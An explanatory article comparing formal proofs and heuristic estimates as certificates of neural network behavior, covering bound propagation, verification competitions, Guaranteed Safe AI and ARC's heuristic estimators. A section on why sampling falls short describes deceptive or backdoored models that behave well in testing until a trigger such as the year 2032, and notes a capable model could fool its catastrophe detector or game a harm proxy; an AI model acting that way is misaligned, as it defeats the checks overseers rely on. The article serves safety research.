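# Heuristic Estimates and Formal Proofs as Certificates of Neural Network Behavior

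## What it means to certify a neural network's behavior

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs on a large set of examples look right. The trained network usually works, but training does not produce a statement of what it will do on other inputs, and a person will not find one by reading the weights.

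A certificate is a checkable argument that supports such a statement about one particular network. It may be as large as the network and unreadable to people, as long as a computer can process it. The two main kinds are formal proofs and heuristic estimates. A formal proof, once checked, establishes its claim permanently. A heuristic estimate is a best guess worked out from the network's structure, and it may need revising if someone notices more structure.

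### The claim

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the institute that developed the heuristic approach. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an AI engineering assistant as its running example. The assistant is a neural network M with fixed weights. It takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x), which must never be, say, building a doomsday device.

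To express "never" mathematically, we also need an input distribution and a catastrophe detector. An input distribution D is a rule for drawing inputs at random. D might resemble the inputs of ordinary users, or it might be the procedure of a red team, a group that searches for inputs that provoke bad behavior. A catastrophe detector C is a program that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Because C returns only 0 or 1, its average output over D, written E[C(M(x))], is the probability of a catastrophe.

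ARC's *Competing with sampling* suggests building the detector C from several copies of a strong language model that investigate each output together. Running C may take far more compute than running M, which rules out screening every output after deployment, so the checking has to happen in advance.

People make two quite different sorts of claim about M:

- Worst-case: no input in this region makes the network do X.
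- Average: E[C(M(x))] over D is at most p.

A single bad input refutes a worst-case claim, but an average-case claim can be true even if many inputs are bad. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 random bits and p is 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 10³⁰ such strings, so the claim can be true even if roughly a trillion of them are catastrophic. If inputs arrive at random, we should not expect to encounter any of these, but an attacker who picks the inputs could use any of them.

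Proofs and heuristic estimates can both address worst-case and average behavior. A proof can bound an average, as the circuit below shows, and a heuristic argument can address whether any bad input exists. For example, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether some 256-bit input makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 output all zeros. They treat each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs as having an independent 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and estimate a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that at least one does.

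### What sampling offers

The obvious way to check an average claim is to draw N inputs from D, run the network on each, and count the catastrophes. If the true catastrophe rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N runs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) and falls below 5% once pN passes about 3. So N runs without a catastrophe support the claim that the rate is at most 3/N, at 95% confidence. With ten thousand such runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

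Unlike bounding a rate near zero, measuring an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, because the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. ARC gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a naive argument predicts 50%. Distinguishing 49% from 50% takes about 10,000 samples.

At this rate, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the accuracy required. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used 314 trillion known digits of π as a source of random numbers. They turned the digits into about 22 trillion points in a square and estimated π from the share that fell inside a quarter circle. The estimate was accurate to seven digits. An eighth digit would take about a hundred times as many points.

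Sampling is still hard to beat as a general-purpose method because it requires no understanding of the network, and its error bars hold for any weights, provided the samples come from D. It fails on rare events, since a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe that has probability 10⁻¹⁸.

### Sound proofs

A sound proof is a certificate that guarantees its conclusion if the checker and the formal statement are correct. Christiano and colleagues describe the checker as an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns true, false, or no verdict. It returns no verdict until it receives a valid proof, however plausible the statement looks.

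The simplest way to prove a claim about a network with finitely many possible inputs is to run the network on every one. This is infeasible even with 100 input bits, so practical proofs cover many inputs at once. Bound propagation, for instance, works through the network layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each intermediate value.

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme case of a certificate that machines can check but people cannot read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consisted of roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper.

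The definition's two conditions, a correct checker and a correct statement, are not met automatically. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language and checker for formal proofs. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean verifies that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, but experts must still check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. The experts' check can lag behind Lean's. When OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

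Matching the formal statement to the intended claim is harder for a neural network, because the statement has to include the detector C. There is no agreed formal definition of a catastrophic engineering suggestion, as there is of a prime number. Even a correct proof that C never returns 1 rules out only the catastrophes that C would recognize. Sampling and heuristic estimates have the same weakness. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool the detector.

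### Heuristic estimates and defeasibility

A heuristic estimate is also deduced from the network's structure, but it fills gaps in the deduction with a default assumption, the presumption of independence. This means estimating the average of a product, E[XY], as the product of the averages, E[X]E[Y], until someone points out a relation between X and Y. An algorithm that works this way is called a heuristic estimator, and unlike a proof checker, it always returns a number.

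Such an estimate is defeasible, meaning that the considerations so far support it but later ones may overturn it. Much everyday reasoning is defeasible too. Someone who sees a neighbor's car in the drive and a light in the window concludes that the neighbor is at home. Then a friend mentions driving the neighbor to the airport that morning, and that the lights are on a timer. The original evidence is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion. A valid proof can't be overturned this way, because adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid.

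ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of estimating what fraction of the decimal digits of π are 0. No known fact about π favors one digit over another, so the best guess is 1/10. Mathematicians also believe that π is normal, which in base 10 means that every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Trillions of digits have been computed, but Razeto and Rossi reported in August 2026 that there was still no proof, and *On Normality Preserving Operations* (2026) calls the task "a formidable problem" for √2 and e as well. The estimate of 1/10 is about as secure as a guess can be, but an unnoticed pattern in the digits could still prove it wrong.

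An estimate can also be off by chance. The first 100 decimals of π contain eight 0s rather than the estimated ten, but this is no reason to revise the 1/10, because a random sequence would often be off by two. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, "chance", from "defeasibility", the possibility that the argument has overlooked something. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance.

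Sampling can also be wrong, but in a different way. According to ARC, a tester who samples infers that there must be some reason for the average without learning what it is, whereas a heuristic estimate has to be derived from that reason. ARC's later term, "mechanistic estimate", reflects this.

### One circuit, both methods

ARC illustrates the default with a circuit small enough to solve by hand:

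(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3)

Each of the three inputs is a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. How often does the circuit output 1?

Each of the two clauses in brackets is true when both of its bits are 1, which happens with probability 1/4. The circuit outputs 1 when both clauses are true, so the probability that it outputs 1 depends on how the clauses are related.

A sound bound that doesn't use the relation between the clauses must cover every case from the clauses never being true together, which gives 0, to their always being true together, which gives 1/4. The proof therefore establishes that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4. No argument that uses only the two separate probabilities can narrow this range, because each end is reached by some pair of events with those probabilities.

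The presumption of independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

Now someone points out that x2 appears in both clauses. Half the time x2 is 0 and the circuit outputs 0. Otherwise x2 is 1, and the circuit outputs 1 exactly when x1 and x3 are both 1, which has probability 1/4. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This is the true value, because only one of the eight possible inputs (1, 1, 1) produces a 1.

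Suppose a safety rule says that the circuit may output 1 at most 20% of the time. The circuit obeys the rule, but the sound bound of 25% is too loose to prove it. If the limit were 10% instead, the circuit would break the rule, but the first heuristic estimate, 6.25%, would wrongly suggest that it complied until someone noticed the shared bit. Most of the dispute between formal proofs and heuristic estimates concerns these two kinds of failure.

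A proof that accounts for the shared bit also reaches 1/8, so the two methods agree. This is easy in a circuit of three bits. A large network has an enormous number of intermediate values that might be related, and a proof has to account for all of the relations, or its bound will be looser.

The choice between an estimate and a proven bound also matters more as the probabilities shrink. ARC imagines a detector that returns 1 only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of returning 1 is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester can estimate this from about three million runs by measuring each condition separately. A sound bound that ignores how the conditions are related can only guarantee that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶. So if the independence assumption is wrong, the estimate could be too low by a factor of up to a trillion.

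### Why samples are not enough for safety

Training mostly rewards good average performance, and a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs barely affects the average. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior and developers retrain the model until those inputs no longer do. This fixes only the failures the red team finds, and ARC points out that users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search harder than it did.

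Failures that are rare in testing can still be frequent in deployment. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study output probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, because a shift in the inputs can make the worst case much more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviors will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 100 million means ten failures daily. To support a bound that low by the 3/N rule, a tester would need to run the detector on 300 million samples and find no failures.

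Deliberate concealment is worse because a deceptive model behaves well in training and testing in order to behave otherwise later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Someone can also create this effect on purpose by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a secret trigger. Present-day samples won't expose the 2032 model, however many we test. A rigorous certificate about present-day inputs won't either, because it covers only the inputs in D. So D has to give some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to inputs that look like 2032. Sampling from such a D would almost never produce one of these inputs, but we might still detect the danger by reasoning from the model's weights.

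The estimate may not need to be very precise to be useful. ARC argues that a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real situation, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny. A good enough estimate of that probability could distinguish the two models without finding an input that reveals the deception.

Researchers disagree about whether formal proofs or heuristic estimates, if either, can adequately certify a neural network's behavior. Advocates of formal proof want safety claims to rest on arguments that no later discovery can overturn, even if that means claiming less. ARC thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run, and would rely on heuristic estimates backed by a thorough search for structure. Critics of both approaches expect proofs to remain too loose, and estimates too easy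 to overturn, to justify trusting a powerful model.

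## The case for formal proofs

Advocates of formal proof point out that nobody has to trust a proof's author, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one may take an enormous search. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, et al., 2024) notes that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People have to understand that code, but not the proof or the system the proof describes. They could even let an AI model they distrust write the proof, since the checker would reject any invalid step.

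A formal proof doesn't require trusting the network under study either. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, works from the network's weights rather than test results. So if a model misbehaves only in 2032, no valid proof of its good behavior exists for a claim that covers inputs that look like 2032.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't guarantee that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a clean test record applies only to the conditions tested. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure could still fail later, once other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

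The paper compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The example supports understanding a system over only testing it. But bridge engineers did not need formal proofs to reach that rate, so advocates of heuristic estimates could cite the same example.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

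"Guaranteed safe AI" is the paper's name for a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs, but people mostly care about the effects those outputs have on the world. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the specification might forbid approving sequences that help make a pathogen. The world model would have to describe which molecular structures cause disease.

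The paper ranks verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. The paper calls for at least level 8, a search of the possible inputs with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A heuristic estimate would not reach level 9 because it can be too low.

In many designs, the verifier checks each of the network's outputs before it takes effect and never analyzes the network. For example, an AI that translates a program from C into Rust might have to supply a proof that the two versions behave identically. If the translation is wrong, no proof will pass, whatever the network's weights are. This works well for code, but less well for a chatbot's medical advice, which has no formal definition of correctness, or for a network that steers an aircraft and has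 to respond immediately. For the aircraft, someone has to prove properties of the network itself.

### Bounding a network by hand

A network with two neurons is enough to show how such proofs work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 − h2

The two neurons are identical, so the output y is always 0. How close can a verifier get to proving this?

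**Interval arithmetic**, the simplest kind of bound propagation, replaces every number with a range. ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1]. Their difference, y, is at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, so its range is [−1, 1]. This bound is sound but very loose. It allows h1 to be 1 while h2 is 0, which can't happen because both depend on the same x.

**Linear relaxation** keeps some of the connection to x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and it is at least 0 and at least x. To find the highest possible y, we take h1 from the upper line and make h2 as low as the other two lines allow:

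y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x)

The right-hand side is 0 at both ends of the range and peaks at 1/2 when x = 0. Swapping the neurons gives −1/2 as the lower limit, so y lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. No linear relaxation that treats the neurons separately can give a tighter range, because the three lines enclose the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU.

Splitting the range at x = 0 tightens the bound to exactly 0. When x is negative, both neurons are 0, so y is 0. When x is positive, both neurons equal x, so y = x − x = 0.

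The split works because the ReLU is linear on each half, so a linear bound matches it exactly. The same split would not be enough for interval arithmetic, which still puts both neurons in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1] on the positive half. Using intervals alone, we would have to cut that half into about 100 pieces to bound y within 0.01 of zero.

### Scaling up

In a larger network, each neuron adds up the previous layer's values, multiplied by weights, and applies ReLU to the total. Interval propagation bounds that total from above by using the top of the range for each value with a positive weight and the bottom for each value with a negative weight. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But each layer's overestimates feed into the next, so the ranges can become too wide to be useful in a deep network.

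Linear relaxation is a more careful way to bound the same network's output. If a neuron's total z can be anywhere from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The verifier substitutes these linear bounds backwards through the layers until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the network's input.

The upper limit depends heavily on the slope α. In the two-neuron network, a slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper limit of 1, no better than intervals, while a slope of 1/2 gives 1/2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is similar to the method used to train networks.

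If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes, it picks a neuron whose total could be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. It bounds each case, sets aside the ones it has proved, and splits the rest again. Given unlimited time, this produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the claim. But 50 undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact verifier, delays splitting as long as possible, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

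A cleverer algorithm probably won't remove that worst case, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method that found one whenever one exists would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks for true-or-false values of a, b, c and other variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". We can turn it into a network as follows:

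- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- The clause "a or b or c" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if all three are false and 0 if any is true. For "not a", we write 1 − a in place of a.
- For each variable we add ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is positive unless a is exactly 0 or 1.

The network's output is the sum of all these terms. None can be negative, so the output reaches 0 only if every term is 0, which means the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 0 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

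*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof that reachability is NP-complete and shows that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Proving that no counterexample exists may be harder than finding one. A single input is enough to disprove a claim, but if NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, some true claims about ReLU networks have no short proof.

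These are worst-case results, though, and don't show how hard it is to verify a typical trained network. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but we need experiments to find out how much this helps in practice.

### What verifiers can prove today

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives verifiers a network, a claim and a time limit, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It has grown from the 8 teams and 16 main problem sets that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 main sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in those sets, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182.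 Its results on seven of the sets show how much the problems vary:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | Safety in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Correct label for variants of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
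| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

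Most of the claims concern local robustness. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to an image and to every other image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each color value. For the vision transformers, the allowed change is 1/255, a single step of brightness. The images have 3,072 color values, and each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so one proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images. But these images look identical to a person, and the proof doesn't cover a new photograph of the same object.

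A few input sets cover everything a network might encounter. The control-system claims apply to all states within specified limits, but those networks have at most six inputs, and the aircraft networks have five.

Some of the 18 claims in the 138-million-weight result involve changing only a single pixel, which makes the result less impressive. The tools had far more trouble with the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. These transformers are also much simpler than those used in practice, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims. This deserves caution because the set's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal when a verifier "proves" false claims. They also removed the images that were easy to verify, so the solved fraction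 is a poor guide to how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image.

The original verification runs on the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Training networks to be verifiable helps, but it makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report a network trained this way that labels 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changes of up to 2/255 wouldn't alter the correct label. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labeled only 57% of the images correctly, and the share with proofs fell to 35%.

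The competition also shows that neural network verification still mostly lacks small trusted checkers. The verifiers are large programs, and several lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, received no such penalties, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. But when vibecheck reports that no counterexample exists, users have to trust the program, because the rules don't require a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

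### What soundness doesn't cover

Even in the competition's small problems, the formal statement can differ from the claim people care about. In the sentence-classification set, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded a sentence in various ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The formal statement is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A user's rewording could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not matter.

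Specifying "never gives harmful advice" is much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable AI optimizes against it and finds actions that satisfy it but still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and conclude that the specification has to become more accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

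Advocates of formal proofs have several replies to the objection that safe behavior is hard to specify. Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. Developers can specify the safety of a whole system even when they can't specify each part. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, for example, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to formalize. AI models can help by proposing specifications and looking for cases where two of them conflict. And some useful specifications are already simple, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

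The world model may be wrong as well. One proposal is to build this uncertainty into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This keeps the guarantee accurate but can make it weak. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that to 99% would take an error rate of about one in 100,000, which someone would have to justify.

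The paper also argues that an AI capable of carrying out a dangerous plan must be able to predict the world accurately, so accurate world models must be possible. This is not fully convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try. The paper's better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

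Finally, most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. A network adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so its actual output can fall outside the proven range. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that every verifier tested was vulnerable to networks built to exploit this problem.

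This gap has a known technical remedy, unlike the trouble with specifications. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modeling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks whose low-precision weights avoid the issue. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, Szász and colleagues argue that guaranteeing the behavior of the network as deployed takes significantly more computation.

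### From AI models to what they write

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that involves the paper's authors is Safeguarded AI, a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, aiming to show that powerful AI could do economically valuable work behind a gatekeeper and to build a consensus that such AI should be deployed only that way. In May 2026 the program's director, Ammann, set out a different plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than the program expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other designs.

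The new plan starts with cybersecurity, where formal proof has a good record. In an earlier US military program, software components with formal proofs withstood sustained red-team attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the human labor of writing the proofs, and AI can now do more and more of that work. Ammann also wants AI to search for proofs about systems that contain neural networks, such as a power grid with a neural controller, and a small trusted program to do the final check.

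This makes the case for proofs more practical but narrower. Verified software would limit the damage that a hostile AI could do by hacking, but it would not establish whether the AI is hostile. People would also still have to understand and audit the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which is the hardest part to automate. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on those specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

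## The case for heuristic estimates

In the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic allowed the output to reach 1 because it did not rule out h1 being 1 while h2 was 0. A large network has far more interactions between parts to rule out. Most of them are incidental, and there is no reason to expect them to matter, but there is often no short proof that they don't.

ARC bases its case for heuristic estimates on this difficulty, which it also finds outside AI. Cryptographers expect the output of a good hash function to look random, and physicists expect a gas to spread evenly through a room. Both expectations rest on a lack of structure, which is very hard to prove. ARC proposes instead to assume no structure, make a best guess, and revise the guess when someone finds structure.

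Christiano and colleagues suspect that true but unprovable claims are common. Suppose a complicated function f turns each whole number into 0 or 1 with no pattern. If the outputs behave like coin flips, then it is almost certainly true that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1s. But a proof would have to use some structure in f, and f has none. On this view, mathematicians prove so much because they choose subjects with enough structure to make proofs possible.

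Suppose 15 balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction, and we want the probability that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. The balls' positions and velocities make up 60 numbers, and the exact probabilities soon become too complicated to track. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the four numbers for a typical ball, and the answer is extremely close to 50%. The same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules. To prove that such an estimate is right for a large system, someone would have to show that the colliding objects almost never form anything that changes the outcome, such as life.

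### Twin primes

Number theorists have long made estimates of this kind. The main example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is estimating the number of twin primes up to some large number N. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, but if we presume that the two events are independent, it is about 1/(ln N)². That gives about N/(ln N)² pairs, which grows without limit as N increases, so we would expect infinitely many twin primes. This is the twin prime conjecture, which was unproven when Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022.

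The estimate improves as we notice relations between x and x + 2:

- If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime.
- A prime x above 3 is not a multiple of 3, which makes x + 2 a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. Its chance of avoiding 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4.
- The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for the prime 5, 35/36 for 7, and so on.

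Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32. The result appears to agree with actual counts of twin primes, and a further correction that mattered for large N would be a major surprise.

The same method can fail completely. For x and x + 1, it again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 reflects only the randomness that the method assumes, and doesn't account for the possibility that the argument leaves out a relevant fact.

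Other failures are harder to spot. If we presume independence, we expect the equation a³ + b³ = c³ to have about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many overall. A search up to a million finds none, which would have only about a 5% chance of happening if the estimate were right. An algebraic identity explains why there are none. It turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

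In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument instead predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

To see how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own method without a formal standard. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

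### The estimator G

Applying this reasoning to a neural network requires a program to replace the mathematician's judgment. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write this program's output as G(Y | π). Y is a formal expression for a number, such as a network's average output, and π is an explanation made up of one or more formal arguments about Y. The output is a best guess at the value of Y given π. G does not search for arguments, so the quality of its estimate is limited by the explanation it receives.

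Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an average of 4.5 per digit and an estimate of 90 for all 20. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Given proofs of all 20 digits, G's estimate is 78, the exact sum.

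The first proof was correct, but it moved the estimate away from 78. This can happen with any estimator, so the 2022 paper does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. It asks for six other properties, known as coherence conditions:

- For any constant c, G(c | π) = c. This rules out arguments that change the value of a number already written down.
- G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π). This is linearity, and it rules out estimates of the parts that don't add up to the estimate of the whole.
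- Any proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives. So a heuristic argument can't override a proof.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X does not change the estimate of X. This rules out swaying G with padding.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference, so nobody can win by having the last word.
- If nothing in π suggests that X and Y are related, G(XY | π) = G(X | π)G(Y | π). This is the presumption of independence. It rules out assuming a correlation without a reason.

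Linearity rules out one simple candidate, which takes the midpoint of the proven range. Suppose all we can prove about A and B is that each is 0 or 1. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

If someone proves that Y lies between two limits, the first three conditions together guarantee that G's estimate will too. An estimator that met them would accept formal proofs as a special case. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six conditions. They could state the conditions on irrelevant arguments and independence only informally.

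The 2024 paper adds the principle that G should not be able to predict its own errors. Before G receives the proof about √101, its prediction of its next estimate should be 90, the same as its current estimate. If it predicted 91, its current estimate should already be 91. However, an estimator could satisfy this rule trivially by handling expressions that mention G as a special case.

### Deduction and induction

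Suppose a program maps each n-bit input to 0 or 1, and a simple heuristic argument gives 0 as the estimate of its average output. Someone then runs the program on a hundred inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. What should the estimate be now?

Sampling estimates the average output as 1, assuming the hundred inputs are typical. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred known outputs contribute that much to the average and, without a known reason for the 1s, the estimate for every other input stays at 0. If n is 100, the result is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

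This is usually a much worse forecast. If the inputs were random, the true average is very likely above 0.97. Christiano and colleagues accept that sampling is more convincing in a case like this, but it doesn't show why the program returns 1. ARC calls reasoning from samples inductive because it works backwards from observed outputs to an unknown cause, whereas deductive reasoning works forwards from the program's definition to its outputs. ARC believes that if the program always returns 1, a short explanation exists, and G should return 1 once it has that explanation. Until then, researchers can infer from the gap between the estimate and the samples that they have missed something.

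The distinction matters most for a deceptive model, because its behavior in tests is a poor guide to what it will do later. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, states the rule that a mechanistic estimator must never assume unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. This applies to a network's components as well as its outputs. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated on other inputs.

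A mechanistic estimator may still use random numbers. The same account gives the example of estimating the average of a function λ over the first 2³⁰ numbers (about a billion), where λ is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Sampling and the mechanistic estimator could both add up the values of λ for m randomly chosen numbers. Sampling then divides the total by m, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰ because it counts λ as 0 for every unchecked number.

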